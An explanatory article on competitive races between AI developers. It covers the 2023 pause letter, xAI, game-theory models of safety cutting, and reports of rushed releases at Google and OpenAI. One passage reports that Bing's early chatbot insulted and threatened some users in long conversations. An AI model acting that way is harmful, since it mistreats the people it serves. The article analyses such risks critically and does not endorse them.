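# Race dynamics between AI developers as an argument for and against slowing down, with the founding of xAI as a test case

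## What is a race between AI developers, and what did the 2023 pause letter ask for?

In artificial intelligence (AI), race dynamics are the pressure on each developer, whether a company or a state, to move faster or take more risk because others may get ahead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

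People draw opposite conclusions from this rivalry. Some argue that a developer or country that slows down only loses its place to a rival, perhaps a less careful one, so it should keep going. Others argue that the technology is dangerous because of the rivalry, so the rivals should slow down together.

Elon Musk's company xAI is a good test case because Musk seems to have acted on both conclusions, for and against slowing down, in March 2023. He incorporated xAI on 9 March and later that month signed a public letter asking every AI laboratory to pause.

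### Speed, safety and coming first

The word "race" covers several contests. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) lists races for talent, the best models and the best test scores, as well as races to AGI and RSI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that does most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

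The word also conflates three kinds of behaviour, though a developer can do any one of them without the other two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes all three in its definition of competitive dynamics: developers build and release systems rapidly, do so for strategic or economic advantage, and become more likely to release something unsafe as a result.

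Companies can compete on speed without the slowest losing permanently or the product being dangerous, as phone makers do when they rush out a new model every year. But speed can reduce safety even when nobody cuts the safety budget. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would take both time and resources away from safety research, and these are separate losses. If a laboratory keeps its safety team the same size but halves the interval between models, the team has half as long to examine each one.

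*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) considers a company that speeds up by spending less on safety work, such as testing, security or studying a system's effects. This improves the company's expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut safety work too. This is usually called a race to the bottom. In the outcome that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes, all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and are in roughly the same position as before.

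*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists things that can change the outcome of this competition, including legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of a product that works reliably. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei uses "race to the top" to describe the competition his company, Anthropic, hopes to start, in which good safety practice at one firm pushes the others to match it.

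In the narrowest sense of "race", the aim is to come first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that an actor races to AGI when its main motive in developing AI is to go faster and so get there before anyone else. A race in this sense needs a finish line, which is why the paper says there is no such thing as a GDP race. It also needs a prize that the runner-up does not share. People usually have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. Without that prize, the paper notes, losing is much less frightening. So a person can agree that AI companies are in a great hurry and still deny that they are racing in this sense.

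Each of the three needs its own evidence. A company that releases a new model every few weeks is moving fast, but the releases don't show whether it skipped any tests or whether its managers believe the race has a finish line. The remedies differ as well. A law that requires safety tests addresses skipped tests, but it may do little about the general pace, and it will hardly reassure a government that expects the winner to rule over the runner-up.

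### The developers and their compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Its lead is the distance between it and another developer, measured in capability or in months of progress. An entrant is a company that joins the competition after others have established a lead. In September 2026 Connor Martin, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counted four top American companies:

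- OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic, under Amodei, makes the Claude models.
- Google makes the Gemini models in its laboratory Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis.
- xAI, Musk's company, makes Grok, and has operated as SpaceXAI since its merger with SpaceX in February 2026.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models, and so do several Chinese companies, of which DeepSeek is the best known abroad.

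All of them need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the model some text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times. With more compute, developers can use more adjustable numbers, more text, or both, and the model's predictions get better. As predictions have improved, abilities that people care about, such as writing working software, have tended to improve too.

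Rendall and colleagues write that turning data and computing power into steadily better performance has been the dominant pattern in the field for at least a decade. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, relied on the same pattern in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff wrote that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for the resulting model's power.

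It is only a proxy, because better methods get more out of the same chips, and methods may still have a lot of room to improve. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that developers were using hardware to make up for "incredibly lousy software". He cited the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

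Because capability depends partly on compute, a new entrant with enough money can buy some of what the leaders have. The biggest training sites are also hard to hide, so anyone who wants to limit AI training can count the chips and the buildings that hold them. Tegmark said in the same interview that very few companies make the chips, and that the buildings draw megawatts and are visible from space.

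### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter of about a page and a half, dated 22 March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most of the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

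The letter mainly asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write a shared set of safety protocols, enforced by outside auditors, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help lawmakers set up AI regulators, track large pools of compute, establish liability for harm and provide public funding for safety research. Most AI research could continue, including work to make existing systems more accurate and reliable, and companies could keep selling the products they already sold.

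The letter mentions a race twice. In the opening paragraph, the authors describe laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control. Later they describe the pause as a step back from "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". In both passages they object mainly to speed and scale. They do not accuse any company of skipping a particular test or mention a decisive prize for the winner.

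The letter also cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used for new models. It responded, "We agree. That point is now."

The institute explained its reasoning about competition nine days later, in its answers to common questions. Its staff believed that the leading laboratories would like to pause but might feel unable to while others kept training. A public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure, which explains the letter's requirement that the pause include "all key actors". When answering the objection that other countries would catch up, the staff said that six months was too short for that and that nobody wins by launching an uncontrollable system. They gave no figures to show that six months was too short.

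The letter contains no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", and the institute only later suggested a threshold of training compute as one possibility. The letter also names no one to check that the laboratories had stopped, which was a serious omission because the proposal depended on each laboratory trusting its rivals to stop.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March. The number reached 27,565 by 5 May and passed 30,000 by September. The early lists included people who had never signed, because pranksters had added their names, and the institute had to tighten its checks.

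Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the genuine signatories. Musk signed as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. A few signatories worked for companies that built AI models. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, Connor Leahy ran a smaller laboratory named Conjecture, and three others were researchers at DeepMind. The institute's list of prominent signatories does not include the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, whose agreement a pause most needed. Fortune (2023) reported in May 2023 that Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". That month he signed a different and much shorter statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

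No major developer paused. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work as "still charging ahead". Gizmodo (2023) reported that OpenAI had released newer models and that Meta and Amazon had moved resources into AI. A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up, citing their huge investments in training infrastructure.

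In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start "for some time", as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. So for a while OpenAI may not have been training the successor that the letter was mainly aimed at. But it had promised its rivals nothing, no outsider could check its claim, and it could start training whenever it liked.

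Tegmark told Albergotti he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal was to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down. He did well by that measure, since Axios credited the letter with helping to make it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and governments took up the subject within months. But Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" and said its authors had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

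### Pausing, pacing, and who goes first

A pause is a halt in training more capable models, either for a set time, as in the 2023 letter, or until some condition is met. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who argued for pacing in September 2026, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time over each model to align it, meaning to make sure it pursues the goals its makers intend, and outside assessors would confirm that they had. He wants some assessors to be embedded evaluators, who come from an independent organisation and have lasting, employee-like access inside the developer.

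Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the day were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for research, but it answers the letter less well, because the letter also called for using the six months to write shared rules and start building regulators, neither of which required a more capable model.

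A pause or pacing scheme can be unilateral, where one developer or country slows down whatever the others do, or coordinated, where several rivals accept limits on condition that the others do too. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a coordinated pause, with government orders as the fallback. The familiar reply that "the others would not stop" is an argument against slowing down alone. It counts against the letter's request only if rivals could not reach an agreement or could not tell whether the others were keeping it.

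## Why would a developer that fears AI still cut safety to stay ahead?

A developer can believe that careless work on AI might end in catastrophe and still cut some safety precautions, because otherwise a rival will get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice mathematically. No team in the model considers any outcome worse than a disaster, but a disaster is still likely if the rivals are close together and care a lot about who wins.

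### The 2013 model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, based on its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins the race.

The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the winner chose s = 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers never finish their AIs.

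A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much worse the team rates a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity can be high without any hatred, for example when a company would go bankrupt if it came second.

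Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the rival's capability is d below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d, because it has to make up for its lower capability by cutting safety further.

If it does that, it wins, and its AI works with a probability just under s − d. So overtaking is worth about s − d to the rival. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival gets 1 − e when it does. So staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The rival undercuts the leader when

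s − d > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can work this out too, so to stay in front it has to keep its own safety down to d/e, the gap divided by the enmity, where undercutting is no longer worthwhile. The risk of disaster is then 1 − d/e. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the risk of disaster is at least 0.4. If the leader tried for 0.8, the rival could cut its own safety to just under 0.5 and win. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the rival, compared with 0.4 for staying behind. When the leader is at 0.6, the rival gets 0.3 either way and has no reason to cut its safety. With the same gap and an enmity of 1, the leader's maximum safety falls to 0.3 and the minimum risk rises to 0.7.

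This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it in small steps, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

The race doesn't change who wins. In the first example, if both teams had been completely safe, the leader would have won and got 1, and the rival would have got 0.5. When they race, they can expect 0.6 and 0.3. The leader would gladly have stayed safe if the rival had. But if the leader is completely safe, the rival can get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5 by cutting corners.

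At an enmity of 1, the rival gets nothing from the leader's success, so it gains nothing from a truce. Fear of disaster restrains a team only if it has something to lose, and in this model a losing team can lose only the benefit it would get from the winner's safe success.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if µ is small, a team can win by skimping on precautions.

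In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es to it, so it gains εes/µ. But it loses ε/n because its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). Doubling the number of teams or the enmity e therefore halves the safety level, except where the teams would choose to be completely safe.

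With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between the teams never lowers the risk. In the two-team race with full information, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent.

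More teams usually increase the risk, but not always when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the winner of a crowded race is seldom weak. Five teams can therefore be safer than two, though only where capability matters a great deal. For instance, with enmity at 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk only slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

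Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because nobody can see that a rival is close behind. Whether it is worse to know everyone's capability or only one's own depends on the model's parameters. They thought ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard AI would be. The assumption of ignorance is a poor fit for companies that compete for the best test scores.

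### What a new entrant changes

Suppose a third team joins the first example, behind the other two and with the same enmity of 0.5. If everyone's capability is public, nothing changes, because the leader already keeps its safety low enough to hold off the second-place team, and a team further back would have to cut safety even more to overtake. More teams can still raise the risk, as the paper found, because it draws capabilities at random, so an extra team may be near the front and narrow the gap.

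Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention different enmities only in a footnote, as a possible refinement. The following extension uses the paper's reasoning but is not one of its results. Each rival limits the leader's safety to its gap to the leader divided by its enmity, and the leader has to stay under the lowest of these limits.

The second-place team still caps the leader's safety at 0.6. Suppose the entrant is 0.4 behind the leader and has an enmity of 1. The leader then has to cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster from 0.4 to 0.6. The entrant has this effect even though it is in last place and will probably never finish. At a gap of 0.4, its enmity has to be above two-thirds to lower the leader's safety at all.

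Judging an entrant such as xAI requires considering both how far behind it started and how much it would mind a rival's success. The leader reacts to the enmity it believes exists, so a mistaken belief about a newcomer does as much damage as a correct one.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar interaction between hostility and distance in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that can deploy a dangerous technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on deploying the technology early. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in the 2013 model a narrower gap can only make the leader less safe. The results differ because states in the newer model learn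 as they go, so a state that has caught up has less need to gamble on something it doesn't understand.

An entrant can also matter because it splits the industry's resources among more firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Asked why they would, Dziuda said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

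This directly explains why a developer that fears AI keeps going. It applies less neatly to an entrant with a lot of new money, because the result on the number of firms holds the industry's total resources fixed. In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

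### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners would both be better off keeping quiet, but each does better by betraying the other. It could also be a stag hunt, an idea that comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

The difference between them comes down to one number. Suppose that two developers can each be careful or rush, and that the payoffs to one of them are as follows:

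| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Rush, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Rush, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush and get a payoff of 2 each, although they would have got 4 each by being careful. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gets 5 from rushing and only 4 from being careful.

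In the stag hunt, a developer wants to be careful if its rival is. It rushes only because it fears being the only careful one. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from rushing, so being careful is better when p is above two-thirds.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* uses a general version of this table to identify what makes cooperation more likely. Developers are more likely to be careful if they trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, or would lose more by all rushing. It also helps if a developer loses little by being careful alone and gains little by rushing alone. Any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but reassurance, which can be enough in a stag hunt, doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. Somebody has to change the payoffs,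 for instance with fines for unsafe products.

The same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous it is to cut corners. This follows from the payoffs in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models a race where a team that skips precautions works faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything. Suppose the race is short, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way, and careless teams are 1.5 times as fast. If the prize is worth 1 per round of work, two safe teams share it and get 0.5 each.

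If the chance of a setback is 60 per cent, a team that cuts corners alone takes the whole prize sooner and has an expected payoff of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, while the safe team gets nothing. If both cut corners, each expects 0.3, and if both stay safe, each expects 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each team does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither did.

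If the chance of a setback rises to 70 per cent, cutting corners alone is worth only 0.45, so neither team wants to be careless if the other is safe. But if the other is careless, it is still better to be careless too, because that is worth 0.225, while staying safe is worth nothing. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk passes two-thirds.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers who tend to copy the most successful ones. In a short race at this speed, they found a conflict between private and common interest only when the risk of a setback was between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, the developers came to act safely without regulation. Below it, they were better off all being careless, and forcing them to be safe could reduce their welfare. This may be true of the developers, but in the main version of the model a careless team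 harms only itself, so the result doesn't show that the public would be better off accepting a one-in-four chance of an AI catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, built a very different model and found a similar pattern. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit.

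If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium for developers. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At levels of danger in between, developers can settle stably into either racing or pacing themselves, much as in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other does and to act alone if not.

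In one of the paper's examples, the danger is 0.9, within the range of 0.5 to 1 where racing and pacing are both stable. By the paper's formula, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 for every unit of their initial rate of profit if they both pace, compared with 0.345 if they both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than it would have got from racing, so it has good reason not to slow down first even if it would prefer that both firms pace.

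*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much gloomier model, in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. Each player compares what happens if it deploys first with what happens if its rival does. The catastrophe is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out.

The two models differ on whether a developer can reduce the danger by slowing down or can only change who causes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down keeps the most advanced AI closer to what is safe until its rival catches up. This helps if the rival is a year behind, but the other, more pessimistic model is probably more accurate if the gap is only a week.

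Economists also disagree about how much one firm can achieve by slowing down first. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan (2026) found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that competitors slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every laboratory. Nobody has yet tested this on actual AI companies.

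Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 volunteers who had played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more at once but raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

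Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. These results fit poorly with models in which the size of the danger determines whether people race.

When the researchers went back to look for other patterns, they found that players copied each other. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were over 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just made one. There was weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices and players who were behind made more, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Setbacks hit only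 the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a rival's mistake would ruin them too.

### If the winner does not take everything

In the 2013 model, only one team finishes. How much this matters depends on enmity, which is how much a team loses by coming second. A runner-up that can still run a profitable business loses little, so its enmity is low. If the gap between the leader and the runner-up is 0.3, the leader can be completely safe as long as enmity is no higher than 0.3.

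The advantage of coming first may sometimes be overrated. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clear. Some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. The paper therefore presents its analysis as a pessimistic scenario, in which being first has at least a moderate advantage.

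*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that rivalry can make firms deploy too slowly or too early. A firm may delay its own product to learn from what happens to a competitor's, and if every firm does this, too few products reach the market. But when being first is valuable, firms deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. That is a concern in AI, where most developers train the same kind of model on the same kind of chip.

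Gan considers what would happen if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race, and in the model they slow down to the pace they would have agreed on. In practice, Gan says, companies publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish.

Still, firms can race even when no single firm will win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stay in business until there is a disaster. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, which is enough to make them race when the danger is low.

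### If safety does not always slow a developer down

Armstrong and colleagues subtract s from c, so each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If we extend the model so that a unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit, a rival that is 0.3 behind has to give up 0.6 of safety to catch up. This doubles the ceiling on the leader's safety. With enmity still at 1, the ceiling rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues recommend something similar when they suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where there is little to gain from taking risks.

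Safety work can also help a company build a better product. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that a company in a hurry will still cut safety work if spending the money elsewhere would add more speed.

The same paper suggests that drug companies, which are also in a hurry, probably don't race to the bottom because regulators, courts and customers have made selling unsafe drugs expensive. A race to the bottom is therefore more likely in an industry where other people bear the losses from a company's accidents.

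Making the technology itself safer can backfire. Stafford and colleagues found that when states are holding back from the most dangerous version of a technology, making it safer may persuade them to use it, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The extra use can cancel out or outweigh the safety improvement.

Racing can be dangerous even if developers don't skimp on safety, because speed alone leaves less time for safety research. Gan models this danger over a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, each laboratory spends a fixed 5 per cent of its compute on safety research and decides only how much to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up at the same rate each month, however fast the AI improves.

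In Gan's main example, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to suit all three, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they kept racing but had to spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety, the chance would still be 53.6 per cent. In this example, a rule about safety budgets lowers the risk much less than a rule about speed.

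None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research, as they do in the example. Because Gan built that assumption into the model, it can't provide independent evidence that competition makes real companies go that fast. It is more useful for showing how much time and safety could be lost in a race if the scenario were roughly right.

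### If there is no finish line

In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once, and the race ends when one of them wins. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that AI may be more like a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead and there is no finish line. They would still have a reason to hurry, especially if they were close together, but they would also have to deal with each other again.

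Han et al. and Fudenberg and Koh both find that this can make a large difference. In Han et al.'s simulations, careless developers usually take over in short races, where the final prize makes up most of the winnings. In very long races, the steady income from each round matters more, so safe developers tend to win out, along with those who start out safe and then copy their opponent.

Fudenberg and Koh describe how firms could keep to a slow pace without a government enforcing it. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other breaks the arrangement. The threat to race is believable where racing and pacing are both stable, because once one firm races, the other's best response is to race too.

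The threat works only if each firm notices quickly when the other speeds up. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a firm could race in secret for months and build a lead that its rival might never close. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing fails if firms take too long to detect that a rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting what a company's unreleased models can do.

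Information is therefore helpful in their model, although it is dangerous in the 2013 one. Teams that make a single choice can learn only how close their rivals are, but repeated choices also let them find out who has cheated and respond.

A threat of future consequences does not deter a company that expects to have won the race by then. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that very rapid progress may turn a race played over many rounds into one played only once, which gives developers less reason to cooperate. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement within a year or two has little use for its rivals' goodwill after that, and rivals who know what it expects have little reason to trust it now.

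## What evidence is there that competition makes developers hurry?

The evidence that rival AI developers speed up each other's releases is fairly strong, and includes leaked memos, launch dates and executives' remarks. The evidence that they lead each other to do less safety work is weaker. Most of it comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some from company policies that allow weaker safeguards if a rival is careless.

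### Releases brought forward

In late 2022 Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Two weeks later CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. A week after that, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to work on AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023.

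The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a new version of its search engine Bing, built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Both products started badly. A Bard advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some users in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

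Google changed its mind in about ten weeks, which is too short for the technology to have become much better or cheaper. Siegler writes that the race caught Google "flat-footed" although it had developed the underlying technology. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but it both threatened Google's search business and showed that an enormous number of people wanted a chatbot. Google might have acted on that demand even without a competitor, if it had discovered it some other way.

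Three years later, OpenAI declared its own code red. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared the code red in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant named Pulse. The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported the memo. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about four weeks after GPT-5.1.

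Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months and that the memo was not the reason it came out that week. This is plausible, since training a frontier model takes longer than ten days. Such a memo can move staff and perhaps a launch date, but most of the work on the next model is already done by then. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI reacted to a rival. But the projects that Altman reportedly postponed were all commercial, so it is no evidence that OpenAI cut safety work to do so.

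In the autumn of 2026 both companies released models very quickly:

| 2026 | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | | GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected cybersecurity partners | GPT-6 Sol and Luna; cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Late October | Gemini 4 Carbon | |
| Mid-November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, then Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

Google announced four models in seven weeks, from Argon on 30 September to Neon on 18 November (the date on Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026) that OpenAI's top models came 75 days apart. The same article quotes a joke from Google's AI team that they were shipping so fast to free up time for the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

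Google looks much slower over a longer period. Argon came nearly a year after Gemini 3 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Pichai had said in May that the next major model would arrive in June, but it did not. In the meantime Google released smaller, cheaper models, four in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Four releases in seven weeks may therefore mean that Google was clearing a backlog. Models in one family can also share much of their development, so releasing four need not take four times the work of releasing one.

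The long gap is hard to explain by competition alone, because a developer's speed also depends on its staff and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were pulling ahead during those months, which should have made Google hurry more than ever. But Axios reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason for the delay. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed poor allocation of compute and departures from the teams that worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It put Google's chances of returning to the front at zero. Two months later Carbon was in first place on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

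Some rich companies have also declined to race hard. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, although both companies still have teams working on large models. Both have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. In the 2013 model's terms, their enmity is low because they own part of whichever of the two wins.

### Safety work cut short

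In January 2023, the New York Times described a presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google had also set up a fast-track process, the Green Lane, to speed up approval by the employees who checked that its technology was fair and ethical. This is some of the best evidence that competition affects caution as well as speed, because it comes from the company's own slides, concerns the review process itself, and dates from the weeks after a rival's launch.

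Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tested Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance group, had overruled an assessment by members of her team that Bard was not ready. Gennai said instead that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was acceptable. In both accounts, Google launched Bard after reviewers had raised objections.

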